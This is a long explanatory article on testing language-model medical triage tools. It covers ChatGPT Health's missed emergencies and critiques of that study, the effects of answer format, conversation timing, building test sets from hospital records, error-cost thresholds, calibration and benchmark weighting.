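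Repeating a scenario with small variations adds much less information than a new scenario. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of responses, *m* the number per scenario and *ρ* the correlation between responses to the same scenario. Here *n* is 64, *m* is 32, and the gap between the two scenarios implies a *ρ* of about 0.5. The 64 responses therefore carry about as much information as four independent ones (64 / 16.5). One of the journal's reviewers similarly objected that 960 responses are not 960 tests if the variations barely affect the answers.

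At the reviewers' suggestion, the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health triaged them correctly in all 128 responses. Including these would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%, although the service may have changed in the weeks between the two tests. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), mentions the success on clear-cut emergencies but reports that the service under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers chose the mix of emergencies.

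Adding measurements to the vignettes had large effects. It cut the share of needlessly urgent answers from 95% to 34% for patients who could safely stay at home, but raised the number of misses for ketoacidosis from none in 16 to 5 in 16. In one of those misses, ChatGPT Health described the condition as "early or mild". In a scenario about suicidal thoughts, a notice about crisis help appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. But the researchers found no general rule when they tried five more such scenarios, and in one the notice appeared more often with the results. A tester who finds a large effect in one case should look for it in several others before describing it as a property of the system.

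The reviewers also objected that real patients do not write such messages or ask for a single letter as the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a forced choice makes scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that they had tried no other wording and that the format left no room for hedged advice. This exchange predates the published criticism but is the closest there is to a reply to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues also argued that error rates with real patients would probably be at least as high, since real patients give less complete information. This argument is weak because real patients can also answer questions, and a test that does not let a system ask them could make it look worse than it is.

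### The same cases in other formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that tested this criticism and support different conclusions. An earlier version, by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, contained only the first study, and its title attributed triage failure to the format instead of the models' capability.

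In the first study, five general-purpose models judged 17 scenarios. They chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time when they received patient-style messages and could answer freely. The researchers then ran one asthma case 25 times with each answer format, changing nothing else. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it in all 25. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. None of the exam's other instructions, such as the ban on questions, had a comparable effect when the researchers added them one at a time.

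This study has serious limits as a reply to Ramaswamy and colleagues. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Language models had drafted the 17 scenarios under a doctor's direction, and the study's ketoacidosis case was much more obvious than the original. Other language models converted the free-text answers into letters. The researchers also tested the original prompts, which Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care on all 16 variants of the asthma case without measurements, despite the exam format, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 7 of the 16. When the researchers removed the exam instructions from one of these prompts, GPT-5.2's advice became less urgent, the opposite of what had happened with their own asthma case.

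The second study used all 60 original vignettes and six models. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. The models then received both wordings, with and without a requirement to answer with a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct level | Emergencies under-triaged |
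|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time free text did slightly worse overall and much worse on emergencies. The emergency results again come from only four vignettes, and all the misses in the first row came from one of them. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 prompts and missed one of the four emergencies, so it performed much like the other models.

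Every free-text answer scored as a "miss" advised the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", and the language models that scored the answers classified this advice as the latter. About 60% of the free-text answers also made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report, which a single-letter answer cannot express.

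The main disagreement is therefore whether same-day advice with such conditions is safe for someone having an asthma attack. A doctor on the research team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but the sample was small and the doctor's preferred level often fell outside the range the benchmark accepted. Adding a "today" level to the scale, or continuing the conversation with scripted replies from the patient, would have separated vague answers from dangerous ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard the continued conversation as the most important missing experiment.

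These results show that changing the answer format can alter a measured miss rate as much as changing the model would, but the miss rate of ChatGPT Health among its users remains unknown. Yamin and colleagues approach the dispute through the harm that each kind of error does, reanalysing the same vignettes by cost ratio. Some of the original team have since tested OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, and found it cautious (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*), so one product's failures are a poor guide to another's.

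### Letters, instructions and the model's internal state

A model may read a case that describes an emergency and still not choose the letter for one. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (first posted as *Internal Representation, Not Clinical Knowledge*), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to detect emergencies from the numbers that a model computes as it reads. While the model was reading the case, the classifier detected emergencies almost perfectly in both formats, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. By the time the model was about to answer, the AUROC had dropped to about 0.8 in one model and to chance in another.

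The paper suggests that the format mainly affects how the model selects its answer, not how it reads the case. But the AUROC dropped about as much just before the model gave a free-text answer as just before it gave a letter, so the drop alone cannot explain why the two formats give different results. Altering the internal features most associated with the format also changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

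The smallest model in the paper, Gemma 3 4B, scored 55% with letters and 72% in free text. In another experiment, the researchers reassigned the four letters to the four answers in every other possible order, and the model's average score rose to 70%. Much of its lower score with letters therefore came from which letter each answer had. The larger Gemma model scored 10 points higher with letters than in free text. Testers who use letters should shuffle them, and should not assume that a format that suits one model suits another.

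Longer instructions can reverse which of two models scores higher. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added several paragraphs telling the models to act as an experienced clinician doing remote triage and to choose one of four named destinations. With patient-style messages, GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67%. Without these instructions, and answering in free text, they had scored 74% and 81%. An organisation that compared these two models using a generic prompt could choose the one that performs worse with its own prompt. In hiring, background information about the company in the prompt can also change how a model treats applicants from different groups.

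### When information arrives during a conversation

All these tests gave the model a single message, but in triage, information arrives gradually. The models that Srirag and colleagues tested did far worse with conversations than with completed records, and gained little from the later turns. The study also examined why.

The six models assigned an urgency level to 425 simulated conversations at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, which contained the patient's main complaint, and the others after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining turns. Some models got worse after the first checkpoint. Srirag and colleagues then removed or moved parts of the conversations. Deleting the opening exchange changed agreement with the correct level by between 0.02 and 0.21 at the first checkpoint, on the scale where 1 is perfect, and the effect persisted. Deleting later exchanges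 had almost no effect. When they moved the opening exchange to the end, the scores returned to normal once it appeared. The models therefore seem to depend more on what the complaint says than on its position.

All six models rated the most urgent patients too low, but they did not simply overlook the later turns. When the researchers asked for warning signs outside the opening exchange, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. In the four open models, where the researchers could measure probabilities directly, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. A vote among the models would not solve it either, because they agreed with each other more than with the correct level.

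The three clinicians' nearly perfect scores on these conversations are somewhat suspicious, because nurses and experts often disagree about real records. The software wrote each conversation from a record with a known urgency level, and the simulated patients may have described their symptoms more clearly than real patients do. If so, the models failed on an easier task than the real one.

In the running example of the hospital, if nurses will consult the tool after two minutes, the test should contain the information they have at that point. If they will consult it again when the blood pressure comes in, the tester should also check whether the recommendation changes when it should.

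### A framework for tools that talk to patients

A tool that talks to patients can fail in ways that an urgency score does not capture, such as by asking too few questions or giving advice that the patient does not understand. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework called SAFE-Triage, which scores 13 qualities under three headings: clinical performance, interaction with the patient and the summary for the clinician. The scores come from human raters, automatic measures such as readability formulas, and a language model. The framework also includes simulations of rare and especially dangerous conditions.

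The researchers compared two tools, one using only a prompt and the other a prompt with fixed rules, on 40 written cases. They also measured urgency levels on another 10,030 hospital records.

| | Prompt alone | Prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the reference level | 57% | 43% |
| Less urgent than the reference | 13% | 30% |
| Less urgent, among patients at level 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Clarity, rated by clinicians (out of 6) | 5.98 | 4.96 |
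| Readability by formula (higher is easier) | 73 | 87 |
| Same urgency level when repeated | 85% | 100% |

The tool without rules under-triaged 13% of all patients but two-thirds of those in the most urgent group. Nearly all of these errors were by a single level. The tool with rules was perfectly consistent but wrong more often, and it put 45% of the most urgent patients at level 3 or below. Errors in the most urgent group have little effect on an average over all patients because few patients are at level 1.

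The methods also gave conflicting results. The readability formula gave a better score to the tool that clinicians found less clear. The language model judge and the clinicians rated the same tool higher overall, but their scores for individual cases had an average correlation of only about 0.19. The correlation was just as low for the tool that clinicians scored well below the maximum, so the small variation in their near-maximum scores for the better tool doesn't fully explain it. In a test like this, a language model judge may be good enough to compare two tools but not to identify individual conversations that went badly.

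SAFE-Triage does more to widen the range of qualities testers score than to make the tools' input realistic. Its 40 written cases contained tidy medical histories with a median length of 332 words, far more than most patients would type. Clinicians gave both tools some of their lowest marks for whether they asked enough questions, but testers cannot measure how much harm asking too few questions would do when the histories are already complete.

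### Building a test set from real records

The hospital could build a test of its triage tool in the following steps. The same steps would work for grants, contracts or job applications, with a different document in place of the nurse's note.

1. **Save the prompts that the live software assembles.** For some weeks, the hospital runs the tool on every arrival but shows nobody the output. It stores the full prompt, the time and the model version. Records retrieved months later often contain diagnoses and test results that nobody had at triage, while saved prompts contain only what was available, including blank fields and notes cut off in mid-sentence.

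2. **Take two samples.** A random sample of 500 patients shows the ordinary mix of cases, but at a prevalence of 2% it will contain only about 10 emergencies. The hospital therefore also collects every emergency over a longer period, and uses these cases to measure sensitivity. Precision has to come from the random sample, or from a calculation that restores the true prevalence. If the tool catches all of *n* different emergencies, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, so 100 emergencies without a miss would mean a rate below 3%. Sixteen versions of one patient count as one emergency in this calculation.

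3. **Set the reference answers before looking at the output.** Otherwise a fluent explanation from the model may sway the doctors who are supposed to judge it.

4. **Run the unchanged prompts more than once.** Some answers will differ although nothing else has. A tester who skips this step may mistake such random variation for the effect of a new instruction.

5. **Add cases with an obvious right response.** These include an empty record, a record without the main complaint and a note about a different patient pasted in by mistake. The tool should report that it cannot judge, and the hospital should check that the software does not then place the patient in the ordinary queue by default.

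6. **Change one feature and compare each case with itself.** The tester might define a vague term, supply the full note instead of the first page, or replace the nurse's wording with the patient's. Suppose that, out of 200 cases, the tool judges 18 correctly only with the old prompt and 6 correctly only with the new one. The other 176 have no bearing on which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, the 24 cases that changed would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. It detects smaller differences than a comparison of two separate groups of patients would, because each patient serves as their own control. The tester should also list which emergencies changed, since a prompt can improve the total while missing more of them.

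7. **Test the combination that will go live.** Effects do not simply add up. In the asthma experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash recommended emergency care in 24% of runs with the forced letter alone and in 55% with the letter and all the other exam instructions together. Testing every combination is seldom practical, but the hospital can test the current prompt, the proposed prompt and the few pairs of changes most likely to interact.

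8. **Read a sample of the raw answers.** Software usually extracts the label from the model's text, and it can go wrong too. An early version of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' extraction program could not handle bold type and similar formatting, and so recorded some models as too cautious when they were not. Fifty answers read by a person would normally reveal such a fault.

9. **Keep some patients back until the prompt is final.** Each revision adapts the prompt a little more to the cases used to test it. The hospital should set aside perhaps a third of the patients at the start, including a third of the emergencies, and score them once. If the result is disappointing and the team revises the prompt again, it will need new patients for the next final test.

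## Error costs, thresholds and calibration

A good test set shows how many emergencies a tool misses and how many false alarms it raises, but not how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, which depends on how much harm each error does. Once a hospital has estimated that number, it can calculate which patients the tool should flag and which of two tools would serve it better.

### The threshold formula

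Suppose a patient has probability *p* of being an emergency. If the tool flags the patient, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). If it does not flag the patient, the expected cost is *p* × (cost of a miss). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

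The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is *r* times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *r*). A cost ratio of 10:1 gives 1/11, or about 9%, and 5:1 gives 1/6, or about 17%. A tool that flags only the patients who are more likely than not to have an emergency uses a threshold of 50%, which would be right only if missing a heart attack were no worse than giving a healthy person a bed for an hour.

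The harm of a miss is only the harm that catching the illness would have prevented, because some patients die even when doctors catch it in time. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. The paper puts the risk of death or severe illness at 95% when doctors miss the cancer and 15% when they find it, a difference of 80 percentage points. It puts the risk from needless surgery at 5%. A miss therefore does 80/5 = 16 times as much harm as needless surgery, so the threshold for operating is a cancer probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

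At that threshold, ADNEX finds 98% of the cancers with a false-alarm rate of 39%. A threshold of 31% minimises the total number of errors. It lowers the false-alarm rate to 15%, but the model then misses 12% of the cancers instead of 2%. Researchers often choose the threshold by a statistical criterion like this one or the Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that maximising the Youden index amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence. In the running example, where 2% of patients are emergencies, that would mean a cost ratio of 49:1, which the hospital did not choose.

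Doctors also disagree about how to weigh missed cancers against needless operations. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries about ADNEX, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. A doctor who chooses 5% accepts 19 needless operations for each cancer found, while one who chooses 40% accepts 1.5. Results reported at a single threshold reflect only one of these views, so it is better to report them across the whole plausible range.

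### Expected cost and the mix of patients

To compare tools, a tester can add up the cost of all their errors. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs *r*, then

expected cost per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × [prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × *r* + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate].

This example compares two tools at a cost ratio of 5:1, meaning that one missed emergency counts as much as five false alarms. Tool A has a sensitivity of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the figures from the original test of ChatGPT Health. Tool B, from the running example, has a sensitivity of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. In a test set where 11.1% of cases are emergencies, Tool A misses 57.8 emergencies and raises 88.9 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so its total error cost is 57.8 × 5 + 88.9, or about 378. The table gives the same calculation for both tools at three prevalences, and for two policies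 that need no tool.

| Cost per 1,000 patients at 5:1 | 2% emergencies | 4% emergencies | 11.1% emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 150 | 200 | 378 |
| Tool B | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Flag nobody | 100 | 200 | 556 |
| Flag everybody | 980 | 960 | 889 |

On the test set, B's error cost is about half of A's. At the hospital, where only 2% of patients are emergencies, A has the lower error cost. The order changes when emergencies make up 4% of patients. Test sets usually contain a higher share of emergencies than a waiting room does, so a buyer who compares total errors on such a set can pick the wrong tool even if every measurement is correct.

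In the third row, where prevalence is 2%, flagging nobody has a lower error cost than using either tool. A tool does better than flagging nobody only if its precision is higher than the threshold, and at this prevalence both tools have a precision of about 9%, well below the threshold of 1/6. The tools have the same precision at any given prevalence because each has a sensitivity 4.8 times its false-alarm rate, but B flags twice as many patients. Tool A is therefore never the best choice, because if patients flagged at that precision are worth a doctor's time, the hospital should use B to find more of them, and if they are not, it should flag nobody.

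Few emergency doctors would accept flagging nobody and leaving everyone in the ordinary queue, and those who reject that policy must think a missed emergency is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. The tools start to do better than flagging nobody at a ratio of just over 10:1. At 20:1, the weighted error total is 212 for B, 306 for A and 400 for flagging nobody. The calculation therefore helps to check the chosen ratio as well as the tools.

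This assumes that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the mix of patients changes. They often change too, because when a clinic has few emergencies, the ones it does see may be milder and so harder to spot.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually express the same comparison as net benefit, which counts in true positives instead of costs. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg define it as

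net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) × *w*,

where *w* is the threshold divided by one minus the threshold. That is the same as one divided by the cost ratio, so at 5:1 each false alarm cancels a fifth of a true positive. On the test set with 11.1% emergencies, tool B has a net benefit of 0.107 − 0.036 = 0.071. Using it is as good as finding 71 emergencies per 1,000 patients without a single false alarm. Tool A's net benefit is 0.036. At the hospital the figures are −0.02 for B and −0.01 for A, and flagging nobody always scores zero. Net benefit and expected cost always rank tools in the same order at a given prevalence and cost ratio.

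A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for a model, for treating everyone and for treating no one. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with an invented study of men who may need a prostate biopsy, 10% of whom have a dangerous cancer. A prediction model with an AUROC of 0.79 has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where a biopsy for every man has a slightly higher one. A threshold that low would make sense for a harmless test, but a biopsy is painful and carries a risk of sepsis, so in practice the model is the better choice. A reader can see this from the curve without agreeing with the researchers about exactly how harmful a biopsy is.

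Machine-learning researchers seldom work this way. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reviewed papers from three major conferences and found that most relied on a single fixed threshold or on accuracy among the few top-ranked cases. They recommend a version of the Brier score restricted to the range of thresholds that users might plausibly choose. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures and recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the probabilities given to patients with and without the condition. F1, which is popular in machine learning, was the only measure that failed both of their criteria. An incorrect model can score better on F1 than the correct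 one, and F1 does not properly reflect either statistical performance or the costs of errors.

### Calibration

The threshold formula needs true probabilities. A model is calibrated if 30% of the patients it gives a 30% probability of an emergency turn out to have one, and the same holds for every other probability.

Suppose a model gives 900 of the hospital's 1,000 patients a 5% probability of being an emergency, and 9 of them (1%) are. It gives the other 100 patients a probability of 30%, and 11 of them are emergencies. At a cost ratio of 5:1, the threshold is 17%, so the tool flags those 100. This avoids 11 misses, equivalent to 55 false alarms, but raises 89 false alarms. The model ranks the two groups correctly, but because it overstates the risk, using it is worse than flagging no one.

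The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts cases into bins by stated probability, typically ten, and calculates

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|.

The expected calibration error (ECE) here is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.055. It is small because 90% of patients are in the low bin, where the error is 4 percentage points. The error is 19 percentage points for the other 10%, who are the only patients the tool flags. When emergencies are rare, a plot of stated against observed frequencies near the threshold is more useful than the ECE. A low ECE also does not prove that a model is useful. If 2% of patients had emergencies, a model that gave every patient a probability of 2% would have an ECE of zero.

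The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not reflect any of this. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), an early large study of calibration in language models, shows that results depend heavily on how the tester obtains the probability. The researchers gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people from the US census and had them predict whether the person earned more than $50,000. Facts such as age and occupation do not determine income, so a good model should often be unsure. In one run, the researchers read the probability from the weights the model assigned to the letters A and B in a multiple-choice question, and in a separate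 run they asked the model for a number.

| | ECE, from letters | ECE, as a number | AUROC, from letters | AUROC, as a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (chat version) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (chat version) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B (chat version) | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

When models answered by choosing a letter, the versions trained to follow instructions gave probabilities near 0 or 1 regardless of the real uncertainty. Asking for a numerical probability instead mostly improved calibration but slightly worsened the ranking. Gemma 7B ranked people well with letter answers, but was right only 37% of the time at a threshold of 50% because it predicted a high income for everyone. Calibration also differed by race. In the worst case, a Black person received a score 0.17 lower on average than an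 Asian person with the same true chance of a high income, so under a single threshold, Black people would have needed a higher true chance to be classified as having a high income.

These models are obsolete, and a statistical model trained on 1.5 million census records beat all of them, with an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE of almost zero. But newer models still tend to be overconfident on real patients. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department over five months. The ECE of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.099 to 0.355. Answers were judged against the nurse's urgency level, so a model that was right where the nurse was wrong would look more overconfident than it was, but nurses' errors are unlikely to account for an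 ECE of 0.355.

### A model's estimates and its priorities

A triage model may fail to send an emergency to hospital because it underestimated the danger, or because it estimated the danger correctly but applied too high a threshold. Underestimation requires a better model, while the threshold can be corrected just by changing the instruction or cut-off. Yamin and colleagues designed their reanalysis of the ChatGPT Health vignettes to distinguish between these two causes.

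The researchers asked each model two questions about each patient, in separate conversations so that one answer could not influence the other. One question asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care, and did not mention costs. The other asked whether the patient should go to the emergency room now, yes or no. This yes-or-no question had eight versions: one gave no priorities, and the other seven stated a cost ratio between 1:100 and 100:1 and told the model to minimise the expected cost. The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, which gave 18 configurations.

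The two sets of answers together reveal a cost ratio. If a model refers nearly everyone to whom it gives a probability above 20% and hardly anyone below, it behaves as if its threshold were 1/5, which implies a ratio of 4:1. Real decisions are less tidy, so the researchers fitted a logistic model, which in its standard form is

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*])),

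where *p* is the model's stated probability, *a* stands for the cost of a miss and *b* for the cost of a false alarm. The fit finds the *a* and *b* that best reproduce the decisions. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely when *p* × *a* = (1 − *p*) × *b*, which is the threshold formula again, and *a*/*b* is the recovered cost ratio. Doubling both numbers leaves the threshold where it was and only makes the decisions follow it more strictly, so the ratio is the only part with a meaning. The recovered rule generally matched 80% to 100% of a configuration's decisions.

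When no priority was stated, the recovered ratios favoured avoiding misses, moderately or strongly depending on the model and its reasoning level. A hospital that changes only the reasoning level, perhaps to save money, may therefore change how many emergencies the tool misses.

Stating the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm usually moved decisions in the right direction, but the size of the shift varied by model. With reasoning switched on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their decisions. The two Claude models always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the prompt made a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm or a tenth as costly. Giving the threshold itself ("at least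 0.09") instead of the costs produced similar results.

Asking a model to describe its own priorities works much less well. An earlier study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gave four model configurations diagnostic problems in which they could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The costs that the models reported using, combined with their own probabilities, predicted between 24% and 58% of their decisions. Costs inferred from their behaviour predicted 61% to 82%, though these had the advantage of being fitted to the same decisions. The difference was small for Llama 4 Scout (55% against 61%) but large for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning (24% against 82%). Adding a probability to the prompt also made the models much less inclined to defer, which suggests that information meant to improve a model's estimate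 can change its priorities as well.

### How much of the missed emergencies a threshold explains

Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's failure came from how it weighed missed emergencies against false alarms, not from poor medical judgement. Their main evidence comes from tests of GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered the service. It ranked the cases very well, and telling it to treat a miss as five or ten times worse than a false alarm raised the share of emergencies it caught "by roughly 50%" without increasing false alarms.

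The paper does not make clear whether the 50% gain is relative or in percentage points. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies. A relative gain of 50% would raise that to 72%, leaving about 18 misses in 64 emergency responses, while a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 98%, leaving about one. The same doubt applies to the paper's reported gain of "roughly 30%" on a larger set of cases. The models' answers are public, so anyone can check, but until someone does, it would be unwise to claim that the gain eliminated nearly all the misses.

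The high AUROCs are also based on only two emergency scenarios, asthma and ketoacidosis, which produced all 64 emergency responses. An AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 therefore mostly shows that the models rated those two scenarios above the 16 non-emergency ones. The confidence intervals do not account for the small number of scenarios, because the researchers resampled individual responses instead of scenarios.

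The larger analysis is more informative. It added nine scenarios and counted borderline cases as emergencies, giving 640 emergencies among 1,248 responses, drawn from 20 scenarios. The AUROCs of the models with high reasoning fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. These are still good, but the labels are debatable because the doctors who wrote the borderline cases would have accepted an appointment within 24 to 48 hours.

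Two results count against a pure threshold explanation. First, Yamin and colleagues report that at the same false-alarm rate of 10%, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed, a gap that no change of threshold can close. They suggest that the service may not have followed any single consistent cost ratio. Second, none of the 18 configurations, including GPT-5-mini, favoured avoiding false alarms by default, whereas ChatGPT Health appeared to do so strongly. The product's hidden instructions, or the four-letter answer format of the original test, may have contributed more than any priority built into the model.

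The comparison between defaults is uncertain because the models' probabilities were mostly poorly calibrated. A recovered ratio relates a model's decisions to its stated probabilities, which may differ from the patients' real risks. If a model refers patients when it states a probability of emergency of 17% or more, it seems to apply a ratio of 5:1. But if only 5% of the patients near that threshold are emergencies, it effectively applies a ratio of 19:1.

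It is also uncertain which model ChatGPT Health used. Its published decisions agreed most closely with those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning, which fits the reports but does not prove them. All the cases were written vignettes, so the study provides little evidence of how well any of these models would rank patients in a real waiting room. The study's method is more widely useful than its conclusion about ChatGPT Health, because any tester who can prompt a model can ask for probabilities and decisions separately, and then tell whether a high miss rate calls for a new threshold or a new model.

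### Who chooses the weights

Benchmark designers often choose the costs of errors for everyone who will use the results. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. Gabriel and Olawuyi tested three models on 200 synthetic patients with fever, based on statistics from Nigerian primary health centres. The models had to choose between treating each patient at the health centre, referring them that day and referring them immediately. A single cost ratio can't cover three options, so Gabriel and Olawuyi wrote a cost matrix.

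| Right answer | Model says treat here | Model says refer today | Model says refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The best option for a patient is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the right answer is to treat the patient at the centre, a 20% chance that it is to refer them to hospital today, and a 10% chance that it is to refer them now. Treating the patient at the centre has an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.0. Referring today costs 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.5, and referring now costs 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.5. The patient should therefore go to hospital that day, even though they probably don't need to.

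Gabriel and Olawuyi wrote two more matrices, one for places where hospitals have room to spare and one for places where they are nearly full, and a different option scored best under each of the three. When misses carried a very high penalty, referring everybody immediately scored better than any of the models, partly because half of the test patients were emergencies. When unnecessary referrals carried a high penalty, Llama 3.1 8B scored best, although it referred only 23 of the 100 emergencies immediately and left the other 77 for later that day.

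The third result appears to be a mistake. With the matrix above, the paper reports average costs of 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ranks Llama first. But its error counts do not give these figures. Claude referred 51 "today" patients immediately, kept 4 other "today" patients at the centre and referred 19 patients who needed no referral. Even if all 19 went immediately, the total cost is 51 × 2 + 4 × 5 + 19 × 3 = 179, or 0.90 per patient. Llama's total is at least 34 × 2 + 21 × 5 + 9 × 1 = 182, or 0.91 per patient. Claude's average cost is therefore slightly lower.

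*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a bias benchmark, weights fields of use instead of individual errors. It groups twelve datasets into three tiers. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3, education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and chatbots have a weight of 1. A model's score is the weighted average of its fairness scores, multiplied by 100. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are value judgements and that a hospital or a school might prefer others.

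They also claim that the weights substantially change the ranking of the eight models they tested, but their data don't support this. For all eight models, the "unweighted" score in their results matches the score on a single dataset, a chatbot test called BBQ, rather than the average of all twelve. With a true unweighted average, Claude 4 scores 61 and comes first, as it does with weights. GPT-4.1, which the paper describes as falling from second place to fourth, comes fifth either way. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places, and the models in each pair score within about a point of each other.

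Whether weights matter thus depends on what they are applied to. Changing the relative weight of misses and false alarms can reverse a ranking, because tools with fewer misses tend to have more false alarms. Giving medicine three times the weight of chatbots changed little here, and an average that includes news summaries would not help a hospital choose a triage tool. In both benchmarks, the researchers set the weights themselves. Gabriel and Olawuyi, who work for a company that runs a triage platform, call theirs illustrative and say that health services would need to adapt them before use.

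### Choosing a threshold from local cases

The hospital in the running example should settle its cost ratio before it sees any results, or it may pick the ratio that favors the tool it already prefers. Doctors will not know how to answer if asked for "the cost of a miss". Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many false alarms they would tolerate to find one true case, with a lower and an upper limit. The question should be about patients near the threshold, since an average over all flagged patients includes the obvious emergencies. The hospital should ask patients too, because their views of the harms often differ from their doctors'. If the answers run from 10 to 50, the hospital might take 20:1 as its main figure and check whether its choice stays the same at 10:1 and 50:1.

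If the model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, a ratio of 20:1 would give a threshold of 1/21, or about 5%. They probably are not, so the hospital should find the threshold by testing candidates on its own reviewed cases, as Yamin and colleagues propose. For each candidate, it measures sensitivity on its collection of emergencies and the false-alarm rate on its random sample of other patients, then puts both into the expected-cost formula. The figures below are invented.

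| Flag if the stated probability is at least | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Cost at 2% emergencies | Cost at 11.1% emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 3% | 149 | 693 |
| 30% | 85% | 8% | 138 | 404 |
| 15% | 96% | 20% | 212 | 267 |
| 5% | 99% | 45% | 445 | 422 |

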